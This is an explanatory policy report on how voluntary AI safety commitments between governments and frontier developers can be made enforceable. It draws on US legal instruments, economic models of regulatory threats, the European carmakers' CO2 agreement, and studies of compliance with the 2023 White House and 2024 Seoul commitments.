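# Enforceable Cooperation Agreements Between Governments and AI Developers

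## What a cooperation agreement is and what makes it enforceable

A cooperation agreement is an arrangement in which a firm or a state promises a government that it will behave in a certain way, although no statute directly commands it to. The category is wide. A company that signs a list of safety commitments at the White House has made one. So has a company that accepts terms in return for approval of a merger, a defendant that settles with a regulator, or a state that adopts a model law, meaning a standard text that someone asks, pays or presses states or countries to enact. (American criminal lawyers use the same phrase for something narrower, a deal in which a defendant helps prosecutors in exchange for leniency.)

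In AI, the promises come mostly from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments want early access to these models, outside audits and reports of accidents, but in the United States they have mostly had to request these things rather than require them.

### Why governments ask instead of commanding

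The most obvious reason is that no federal statute requires a developer to let the government test a model before release, and the president cannot easily impose that requirement alone. In May 2026, while the White House was weighing a review system for new models, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) examined the laws the administration might use. The paper quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 because courts would probably reject the strained readings required. It gave more attention to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry toward defense needs. Title I lets the president prioritize defense contracts, Title III funds the production of critical goods, and Title VII lets the government collect information from firms, mainly to find weak points in supply chains. Compelled disclosure of a model does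 not fit neatly under any of these. President Biden relied on the Act for a testing requirement in his 2023 order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in 2025. The law firm Haug Partners also doubts that a president can compel participation without new legislation.

According to Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, the 2023 and 2026 White House pledges both left companies to monitor themselves on the grounds that federal regulation could not keep up with new models. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, agrees about the pace but draws the opposite conclusion. He told KSL, in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, that the gap between model generations is "measured in weeks", so self-policing is "no substitute for hard law".

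Ball and Frazier point out that developers learn what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse. A regulator who writes a rule in advance has to guess which ability to test for, whereas an agreement lets the regulator ask the developer.

A government with clear power to compel a firm can offer an agreement as the gentler option, which gives the firm a reason to accept it and keep it. An enforcement threat is a stated or understood readiness to sue, restrict or legislate if no agreement is reached or kept. A government that seeks an agreement because it lacks the power to compel the firm has less to threaten it with.

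### The public bodies involved

Five American bodies, or kinds of body, come up again and again.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models by agreement with their developers.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices and can put a company under an order.
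- The Commerce Department's export licensing office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, decides which goods, software and technology need a license before they go abroad or reach foreign nationals.
- The Justice Department goes to court for the federal government, and since President Trump's December 2025 order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its work has included challenging state AI laws.
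- State attorneys general enforce their own states' laws, among them consumer-protection statutes and, in California, a 2025 statute on frontier developers.

Under preemption, laws validly enacted by Congress override conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating an entire field. A voluntary agreement between the White House and a company does not normally preempt state law, so Congress would need to enact the proposal to preempt state AI laws in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

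CAISI is the body closest to the models but has the least power over them. (The government renamed it CAISSI in fall 2026, with the final "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Its main agreements date from the earlier name.) Its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, covers voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but includes no right to demand a model. Once a model is public, CAISI can study it as anyone else can, as it did with GLM-5.2, whose files the Chinese company Z.ai had put online for anyone to download. Before release, CAISI sees only what the developer chooses to show it, so a developer could hold back a stronger model or show an early version and keep training it.

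The leading developers do submit models for government testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model is able to do. An inspector with a warrant might not know to ask for these versions. But nobody outside the companies knows how many models were not submitted, so the count doesn't show what share of models has been tested.

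### One promise in five legal forms

A developer might promise to give the government a new model 30 days before release. This example simplifies Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). If the developer then releases a model that nobody in government has seen, what happens next depends on the form the promise took.

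A developer that breaks a pledge, a signed or announced promise that names no penalty and no enforcer, owes nothing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by six companies in September 2026, is a pledge; Infosecurity Magazine reported that President Trump called it morally binding. The pressure to keep a pledge comes from outside the document. Ball and Frazier expect developers to fear headlines about a lab that skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks. Haug Partners are less hopeful, since a developer racing for customers may see no reason to pause for a month. Both could be right at different times, because developers fear bad headlines most after an accident and are most tempted to skip the test when a rival is about to launch.

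If a cooperation agreement is a contract, the government can sue when the developer breaks it, but it has to prove its loss. The usual remedy is enough money to put the injured party where performance would have left it. The loss from a missed month of testing is hard to value. If the model turns out to be harmless, the loss may be close to zero. If criminals use it to attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on the hospital, and the government would still have to prove that testing would have caught the problem. Judges can order a party to perform, but they do so sparingly, and the model may be released before they rule. Drafters can avoid a dispute over the loss by including a stipulated penalty, a fixed sum owed automatically on a defined breach. In an ordinary contract, though, courts enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and one large enough to deter a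 frontier developer might not meet that standard.

A license condition works differently. A conditional approval is a permission, license or decision not to object that a government grants on terms and can withdraw if the holder breaks them. Under such an approval, the Monday release would itself be unlawful. The government would not need to prove any loss, and the developer would have to go to court to get the permission back. This works only if a law requires permission for release, and none does. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 disclaims any authority for "mandatory governmental licensing". Export law comes nearest. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the public market. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a violation can cost $300,000, adjusted upward for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is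 greater, and the exporter can lose its license. But the Act covers transfers to foreigners and was not designed to enforce a testing schedule.

A consent order is a settlement that an agency or court issues as an order, so that breaking it is itself punishable. Suppose the FTC had earlier accused the developer of misleading customers about safety testing, and the developer had settled by accepting the 30-day rule. On Tuesday the FTC would only have to show that the order required 30 days and that the developer gave none, without reopening the old case or proving that anyone suffered. Penalties run above $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a new violation, so a month would cost roughly $1.5 million. A company with billions in revenue could treat that as a fee, unless the FTC persuades a court to count violations differently, such as per user. If a court issued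 the order, the judge can also hold the company in contempt. The FTC can put a company under an order only if it has reason to believe that the company has already broken the law.

A statutory duty binds developers whether or not they sign an agreement. The legislature writes the 30-day requirement into law, defines which models it covers, and names an enforcer and a penalty. A government can also combine a statute with agreements through a statutory fallback, meaning rules already in law that apply to any developer that does not sign or that breaks its agreement. A developer that broke its agreement would lose the terms it had negotiated and fall under the default rules, which the legislature can deliberately make stricter.

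Sanctions become more certain as one moves from pledges to consent orders to statutes, but these instruments also become harder for the government to obtain. A pledge requires only a willing firm, a consent order requires a firm accused of breaking the law, and a statute requires Congress to pass it.

### Five questions to put to any agreement

1. Does the government have authority to make it?
2. Are its terms precise enough that someone could break them?
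3. Who checks?
4. What sanction follows a breach?
5. Does it survive a change of government or of ownership?

Courts are strict about who can bind the government, and this mostly works to the government's advantage. A contract with the United States requires mutual intent, an offer and acceptance, consideration (something of value from each side) and an official with actual authority to bind the government. The Federal Circuit repeated this test in 2006 in *Industrial Door Contractors, Inc. v. United States*, where a contractor had relied on a letter as proof of a settlement and the trial court had found the alleged offer too ambiguous. In March 2026 the US Court of Federal Claims (2026) ruled against a plaintiff who thought the Postal Service had settled a claim. The Postal Service's attorney had no authority to settle for more than $5,000, and the plaintiff conceded that the appearance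 of authority was not enough. A developer that gives up a month of sales in return for an assurance that the Commerce Department will leave its model alone should therefore find out who gave the assurance and whether that person had authority to bind the government.

A document's title does not settle whether it is an enforceable contract. Anchorage signed two memoranda with the federal Maritime Administration, in 2003 and 2011, to rebuild its port, and later sued. In May 2020, six years into the case, Senior Judge Damich (2020), in *Anchorage, A Municipal Corporation v. USA*, still found facts in dispute on whether a contract had ever formed. Agencies can reduce this doubt by naming their legal basis. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, a form for developers who submit models to one of its research programs, cites the statutes that empower NIST to sign. That authority is clear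 but covers only research, and the form rules out using the tests for oversight or certification.

Executive Order 14409 is worded more loosely than the sample promise. It provides for access "for a period of up to 30 days", which is a maximum, so a developer that opens its model for one afternoon stays within that limit. The period is counted back from release to "other trusted partners", who may get the model well before the public does. The provision applies only to a "covered frontier model", a label that the director of the National Security Agency assigns with the help of a classified benchmark, so a developer can ask whether its model qualifies but cannot work out the answer alone. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it released neither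 the document nor the testing metrics. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone has departed from the framework. The choice of verb also affects how firm a promise is. In the December 2026 statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the Accord's signers "committed to" having minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, but said only that they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

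Inspecting developers takes money and some independence from them. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Private auditors could also inspect developers, but the developers hire them, can limit what they see and can dismiss them. The most complete solution would be a public oversight body with continuing power to inspect developers and to require changes or stop a release. Sanger notes that drug companies do not approve their own drugs and Boeing does not certify its own planes. The United States has no equivalent oversight for AI models.

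An agency that checks compliance well still achieves little if the power to punish lies elsewhere. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it was only peripherally involved when the department restricted Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the restrictions now implicitly threaten every developer and have effectively turned the voluntary framework into a license. This argument has merit, though a license normally comes with published conditions and this threat does not. The threat is also crude, because if a developer delivers a model ten days late, the government has few options between bad publicity and an export ban.

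Instruments that depend on one president are weakest at surviving a change of administration. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the White House had known pledges alone would not be enough, and that Biden's executive order followed for that reason. Trump repealed the order on the first day of his second term, and his administration canceled the requirement that developers share safety test results with the government. The testing institute that grew out of the order lasted longer. It became CAISI, and its first agreements with developers, announced in NIST (2024), continued, but the new administration renegotiated them to match its own directives. A change of ownership raises the same problem on the company's side. The buyer of a whole company normally takes on its contracts, and careful drafters write consent orders to bind successors. But a buyer that takes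 only the model, and not the company that made the promise, may owe the government nothing.

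## Why firms sign: bargaining under the threat of regulation

A firm that signs a cooperation agreement takes on a cost that no law imposes. Some firms sign to please customers, employees or investors. Others sign because they expect the government to impose something more expensive if they refuse. Economists modeled this bargaining in the 1990s, mainly for pollution, and pollution agreements have since supplied much of the evidence on whether firms comply.

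### The most a firm will promise

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) presents the standard model. A regulator wants a firm to pollute less and can either negotiate with it or ask the legislature for a rule. The rule would cost the firm C, and the firm believes the legislature will pass it with probability p. Refusing to negotiate therefore has an expected cost of p times C, and the firm will accept any agreement that costs no more than that. If C is $100 million and p is 0.3, the firm will accept an agreement that costs up to $30 million.

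A regulator might settle for a $30 million promise when the rule would make the firm spend $100 million, partly because the first cuts in pollution are usually the cheapest. Suppose the cost rises with the square of the cut, so that cutting 10 units costs $100 million. Then $30 million pays for a cut of about 5.5 units. If the rule has a 30% chance of being adopted, holding out for it yields an average cut of 3 units.

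The regulator also saves the effort of getting a bill passed. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, model this effort as rising with p, the probability of legislation, since the agency has to gather evidence, answer claims that the rule would ruin the industry, and neglect other work in the meantime. Segerson and Miceli (1997) conclude in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* that with a single firm, some agreement always exists that both sides prefer to leaving the outcome to the legislature. The agreement generally cuts more pollution when p is higher.

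A firm can also lower the ceiling by acting early. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the firm can clean up before talks begin, which gives the agency less reason to fight for a law. Suppose the firm spends $10 million this way and the chance of a rule drops from 0.3 to 0.2. If talks then fail, the firm expects to pay 0.2 × $100 million plus 0.8 × $10 million, or $28 million in total. It has already spent $10 million of that, so it will accept at most $18 million of new promises. The agency gets at most $28 million of effort instead of $30 million, and the firm gets credit for volunteering.

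Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that self-regulation of this kind leaves society worse off when an agreement follows it, but better off when the agency's only other option is a law. The result is somewhat fragile, since the early clean-up makes no difference to welfare if the agency can influence how strict the rule is but not its chances of passing. Still, it is relevant when a developer publishes its own safety policy while Congress is drafting a bill, whatever the developer's motives.

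In return, the government has to reduce the threat of regulation, and the firm will concede less if part of that threat remains. If the firm expects a rule with probability 0.15 even after signing and keeping its word, the agreement removes only half the threat and is worth at most $15 million to it. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, a comparison of the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, argues that firms hold back when later changes in the rules could wipe out the benefit of their efforts. The White House is badly placed to prevent such changes because it can promise its own restraint but not that of Congress, fifty state legislatures or the next president.

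### Keeping the promise after the threat fades

The $30 million ceiling applies on the day of signing. The threat of regulation then weakens as the bill's sponsors turn to other things, the agency reassigns its staff and the public loses interest. Suppose that a year later a broken promise would lead to the rule with a probability of only 0.1. Breaking the promise then costs the firm an expected $10 million, so the firm gains by abandoning any promise that costs more than that to keep. A $25 million promise was worth making at signing, but the firm now saves an expected $15 million by dropping it.

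A regulator who anticipates this should value the agreement at around $10 million or find a way to keep p from falling. A penalty in the agreement would do that, as would a statutory fallback that takes effect on breach without a new vote.

Delay weakens the threat of regulation even when the rule is certain to follow. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant 2004) models a regulator that cannot legally enforce the agreement and can respond to a breach only by going back to Congress. The firm compares the cost of complying now with the discounted cost of the later rule, including what it would spend on lobbying to soften it. If the rule would cost $100 million, lobbying included, and arrive three years after the breach, a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year values that loss at about $75 million today. A firm that discounts at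 50% values it at about $30 million. A frontier developer is probably closer to the second firm, because three years covers several generations of models and perhaps the whole AI race.

Glachant points out where this leads. A sufficiently impatient firm will sign with no intention of complying, simply to postpone the law.

Lobbying weakens the law that Congress would pass, which makes an agreement look better by comparison, but it also weakens the punishment for breaking the agreement. In the later article *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, Glachant finds that unenforceable agreements can beat legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. AI developers lobby hard, but they are probably too impatient to meet the second condition.

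### Free riders, and firms that want the rule

The discussion so far has assumed a single firm, but the threat of regulation usually applies to a whole industry. Delmas and Montes Sancho (2010) note that this makes corporate politics a classic collective action problem, because a law affects every firm in the jurisdiction. If enough rivals sign to prevent the law, a firm that doesn't sign gets the same protection without taking on the obligations.

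*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) shows the problem with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units and earns $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16 and threatens a tax of $4 a unit if the firms don't do it themselves. Firms that sign share the cut, so a firm that signs alone has to make all of it.

| | Firm 2 signs | Firm 2 stays out |
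|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 signs** | 96 and 96 | 84 and 100 |
| **Firm 1 stays out** | 100 and 84 | 64 and 64 |

If Firm 2 signs, Firm 1 does better by staying out (100 against 96). If Firm 2 stays out, Firm 1 does better by signing (84 against 64), because meeting the whole target alone costs less than paying the tax. So exactly one firm signs. The industry meets its target, but at a higher total cost than under the tax, since one firm makes all the difficult cuts. With a stricter target of 12 units, it also becomes possible that neither firm signs and the government imposes the tax.

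Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that found a good deal of free riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements run through trade associations. The agency was more concerned about the risk that larger firms would leave the agreements than about the lost pollution cuts.

AI is a harder case than emissions. One firm can make up for another's refusal by cutting its own emissions further, but careful testing at one AI developer does nothing about an untested model from another. If Congress would pass a law after a serious accident at any developer, one developer's signature might only lower p from 0.3 to 0.25, and the signer should pay no more than $5 million for that reduction. A developer might therefore reasonably insist that its rivals sign as well.

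Firms sometimes favor the rule, though the argument so far assumes they dislike it. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which required scrubbers on every new coal-fired generating unit, however clean its coal. Eastern producers of high-sulfur coal had lobbied for this alongside western environmentalists. The requirement undercut the advantage of western producers, whose low-sulfur coal had been the cheap way to reduce pollution.

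In the model, a firm that would gain from regulation has a negative C. If a rule costs it $20 million but brings it $50 million of business from rivals, it gains $30 million when the rule passes, so the threat of the rule gives it no reason to sign. It would want compensation for signing anything that made the rule less likely.

### The European carmakers, 1998 to 2015

The best-documented test of these ideas is a voluntary commitment to cut carbon dioxide from cars. In July 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, committed its members to an average of 140 grams per kilometer for new cars sold in 2008, down from a market average of 186 in 1995. The European Parliament had objected to an agreement in principle and wanted binding limits. The European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) repeats a declaration from that June that the Commission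 would "consider the introduction of binding legislation" if the talks failed. In the text of its commitment, ACEA said it assumed that its commitments, as long as it honored them, would replace any new regulation of fuel consumption or CO2. Firms can rely on such an assumption more in the EU than in the United States, because normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

The agreement was well drafted for a voluntary promise. ACEA accepted a numerical target, a deadline and an official test procedure, and the Commission planned to check the results against data from national governments instead of the industry's own. The weakness was that the target was an average for the whole association. Its eleven manufacturers agreed only to "make every endeavour" to contribute, and none had a target of its own. The intermediate target for 2003 was indicative. If ACEA failed, the Commission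 would consider proposing a law.

The Japanese and Korean associations followed in 1999 with the same target for 2009. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) gives the averages, in grams per kilometer:

| Association | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European (ACEA) | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 157.0 | 152.3 | 145.1 | 140 by 2008 |
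| Japanese (JAMA) | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 159.5 | 153.7 | 142.6 | 140 by 2009 |
| Korean (KAMA) | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 161.1 | 151.5 | 141.8 | 140 by 2009 |

ACEA missed its 140-gram target by more than 12 grams. Getting there from 186 in thirteen years required cuts of about 3.5 grams a year, but between 2003 and 2006 ACEA managed less than one gram a year. The campaign group Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) argues that the failure was already clear by 2006 and inspired the binding targets. In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a law, and over the next three years ACEA's average fell by almost 5 grams a year.

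This fits the model, in which effort falls as p falls and recovers when p jumps. But the Commission attributes part of the drop in emissions to the recession and to government schemes that paid people to scrap old cars, and Transport & Environment adds record oil prices and new car taxes based on CO2. The recession also makes the Japanese and Korean makers look better, because their deadline fell a year later than ACEA's.

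The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) closed the gaps in the agreement. It set a fleet average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre and gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. The target applied to 65% of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012, rising to all of them in 2015. The penalty was €5 per car for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by 5 grams would owe €235 million.

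ACEA's members, by contrast, owed nothing for missing the target set in 1998. Their punishment was a law they might have faced a decade earlier, and it took full effect seven years after the target date. They may well have meant to reach 140 grams when they signed, but the agreement had much the same result as Glachant's delaying strategy would have had.

The law also appears to have cut emissions by less than the official figures show. The European Commission's *Reported CO2 emissions from new cars continue to fall* (2016) puts the 2015 average at 119.6 grams on provisional data, well under the limit. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, used sales from 1998 to 2011 and found that official emissions dropped 14% after the EU announced the policy, while carmakers adopted fuel-saving technology twice as fast as before. But only 30% of the extra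 technology showed up in real driving, and the other 70% came from gaming the laboratory test. He puts the true cut at about 5%, against a target of 18%.

Reynaert blames weak enforcement by the countries that make cars, and calculates that a better test would have made the policy clearly worthwhile. His finding casts some doubt on the figures for the voluntary years, which also came from laboratory tests. A developer whose model has to pass a known safety test faces a similar temptation to game it, whether a pledge or a statute requires the test.

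### Other agreements, with and without a threat

The carmakers were fairly typical. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, a 2003 review based on new case studies, concluded that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches is "often questionable" and their economic efficiency generally low. It also concluded that many would perform better if there were a real threat of other measures. Bryden et al. (2012), reviewing voluntary agreements more broadly, report that some of the most effective are the least voluntary, with sanctions for breach and substantial disincentives for not joining.

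American programs have mostly lacked that kind of pressure. Mazurek, in *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*, counts 42 federal voluntary initiatives since 1988, with more than 7,000 participants by 1998, but these figures measure sign-ups, not pollution. In one of the best-known programs, 33/50, which covered toxic chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency told companies that taking part was "enforcement neutral" (Innes and Sam 2008), meaning they would get no extra scrutiny for refusing and no relief for joining. If that was true, signing did not change p, and under the threat model a firm had no reason to promise anything it wasn't already planning. Companies had other reasons to join, such as reputation. In its later Performance Track program, the agency offered rewards instead, including less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and quicker reviews of water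 permits.

The threat of regulation behind American agreements may be weakening just as agencies come to depend more on the agreements. *Voluntary Regulation* (Inaraja Vera, 2025) describes a growing preference for persuasion over mandates, and mentions the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling that Congress had not delegated to the Environmental Protection Agency a power the agency had claimed. Firms know that such a ruling leaves an agency with little choice except to ask for their cooperation.

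Japan's local agreements have a better reputation. Cities and prefectures there have long negotiated pollution control agreements with individual plants, and Fleckinger and Glachant write that legislative threats usually drive Japanese schemes, as they do European ones. The local form avoids two of the carmakers' problems. Each plant deals with a single authority, so an industry average can't obscure its performance. And a company that hopes to expand will need the same authority's goodwill again, so it still has a reason to keep its promises after signing. Frontier developers are also few enough for the American government to deal with them one at a time, and they come back with a new model every few months.

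### September 2026: who was threatening whom?

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a slower pace of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed. Two days later, President Trump dismissed the idea and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* also reports that the House had one working week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections, and that Speaker Mike Johnson had said AI legislation couldn't be rushed.

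For the rest of the year, the probability of a new federal statute was close to zero, even with several bills in circulation. At a probability of 0.02, a rule that would cost a developer $100 million justifies a promise that costs it up to $2 million. That is enough to get a developer to sign a pledge like the Accord, which followed on September 29, but not to make it hold back a finished model for long.

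The executives' request complicates this, because they seemed to want a rule. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, while a rule that slows everyone costs each developer far less and might even help the leaders. The executives could have made the same public statement out of sincere fear of the technology or a wish to restrain competitors, and the model can't be used to determine which. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The coal producers of 1977 are a partial example, though they presumably expected the regulation to bankrupt other firms. If the executives did want a common rule, the president's refusal removed the threat of regulation and also denied them something they wanted.

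There is a good argument that p was never that low, because Congress is only one source of unexpected costs. The Commerce Department's June export order against Anthropic needed no new statute, and other developers could face similar orders. A 3% chance of an order that costs $1 billion in lost sales has the same expected cost as a 30% chance of a rule that costs $100 million.

A vague threat may even help. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) shows that firms don't always do more when regulation is more likely, as most economists assume they do. In its model, an industry can prevent a campaign for regulation by cutting pollution just enough that the campaign group no longer thinks a fight in the legislature worthwhile. Suppose the campaign would cost the group a tenth of what the rule is worth to it. If the bill has a 15% chance of passing, the industry makes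 a third of the cut that the rule would require, because that is enough to prevent the campaign. At 30% or 50%, preventing the campaign would take a much larger cut and the law is still far from certain, so the industry does nothing and risks the law passing. At 90%, it makes almost nine-tenths of the cut.

A firm that is unsure what would provoke the other side may go even further to be safe. Lyon and Maxwell point to the Chicago Climate Exchange, where 28 large companies promised to cut greenhouse gases by 4% by 2006 while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits.

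The argument from executive action has a weakness, because a threat gives a developer reason to keep a promise only if keeping it makes the threatened action less likely. If the government could impose an export order on a developer that has honored every term, or spare one that has ignored them, the order gives developers no reason to keep any particular term. After June, a developer had good reason to stay friendly with the Commerce Department, but that is a much looser obligation than handing over a model 30 days before release.

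## Pledges without a penalty: from the 2023 White House commitments to the 2026 Accord

Between July 2023 and December 2026, the leading AI developers made a series of safety promises to governments, and no published text attaches a penalty to any of them. The FTC can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but otherwise the main consequence of a breach is embarrassment. For that, a journalist or a senator has to be able to point to a sentence and show that the company did something else. Vague wording in a pledge usually protects the company because nobody rules on its meaning, as a judge eventually would in a contract dispute.

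### The eight commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments that the Biden White House had negotiated. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) sets out the companies' commitments in about three pages. They promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them in search of dangerous abilities, with help from outside experts. They would share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what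 their models can and cannot do. They would also research harms such as bias and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

The easiest promise to break is the commitment to publish reports, including the safety tests performed, for "all new significant model public releases within scope". If a major model comes out with no report, anyone can see the breach. The promise to "work toward information sharing" is almost impossible to break, since a single meeting counts as work. In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, and it is hard to imagine a company that does nothing on either.

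Even the promise about reports depends on which models are in scope. The July signers limited several commitments to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, almost every major model since then is in scope. If the frontier moves, those commitments don't cover a new model that is only the second best on the market. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the White House changed this wording for the September group, whose commitments cover any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Under the July wording, a smaller developer such as Cohere might have signed all eight commitments without ever releasing a model covered by the ones limited to frontier models.

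The commitments also have no clear end point. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text does not specify whether a state law counts, so a company could argue that California's 2025 statute on frontier developers has already released it from some of its commitments. Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order did not cancel the commitments, because the companies had made them separately.

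### What the 2023 signers could show

Wang and colleagues examined whether the companies had kept these promises. They turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and asked all 30 about each of the 16 signers. Two team members scored every answer separately, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. They used only what the companies had published about themselves up to December 31, 2024.

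The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 questions, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta both got 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |
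| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publishing reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Using AI on society's problems | 3 | 35% |

The 92% is misleading because half of the companies made no models that generate audio or images and received those points automatically. Without these four questions, the overall average falls from 53% to about 47%.

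Protection of model weights got the lowest score, which the paper gives as 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The main text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, but the detailed table gives it full marks, which appears to explain the whole difference. Five other companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, or 17%, and Palantir's 3 points would bring the total to 11, or 23%. On either count, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero.

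A zero means the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept its promise, which does not prove a breach. Only the sixth commitment, on reports, obliged companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues accept this but observe that at least one company met each of the three questions on weights, so companies can evidently reveal something without giving away their defenses.

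A point does not prove much either, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing things that worked against the same goal. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter when companies graded themselves. Meta considered that it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers refused the point because they wanted evidence of sharing beyond what was already public.

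The scores also can't show that signing changed any company's behavior. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell the models. The July 2023 signers averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The bargaining model would also predict this, because a promise requires the least change from a company that is already keeping it.

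The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, about a quarter, and the researchers name the ambiguity of the commitments as a core reason. When commitments are this ambiguous, a company accused of breaking one will usually have a defense.

Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from this:

1. Commitments should be precise about the goal and about the evidence that would show a company had met it.
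2. They should fit the company. The White House asked for stronger protection of model weights from companies that mostly do not develop models.
3. They should let the public check. Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing on what they had done about each promise.

Anthropic already had a web page matching each of its commitments to its actions. The researchers present it as an example for other developers but note that such a page does not settle whether the actions are good enough.

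### Seoul: a promise to stop

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The 16 original signers came from more countries than the Washington group. They included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organizations from the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai. The UK government had added more signers by February 2025.

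Each signer promised to write a safety framework and publish it before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agree to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. In the extreme case, signers "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, welcoming this promise in particular.

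A company could clearly miss the deadline for the framework, because the document had to be online by the summit. The promise to stop sounds much stronger but is harder to break, because the company itself picks the threshold, tests the model and decides whether its safeguards are enough. It can also change its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

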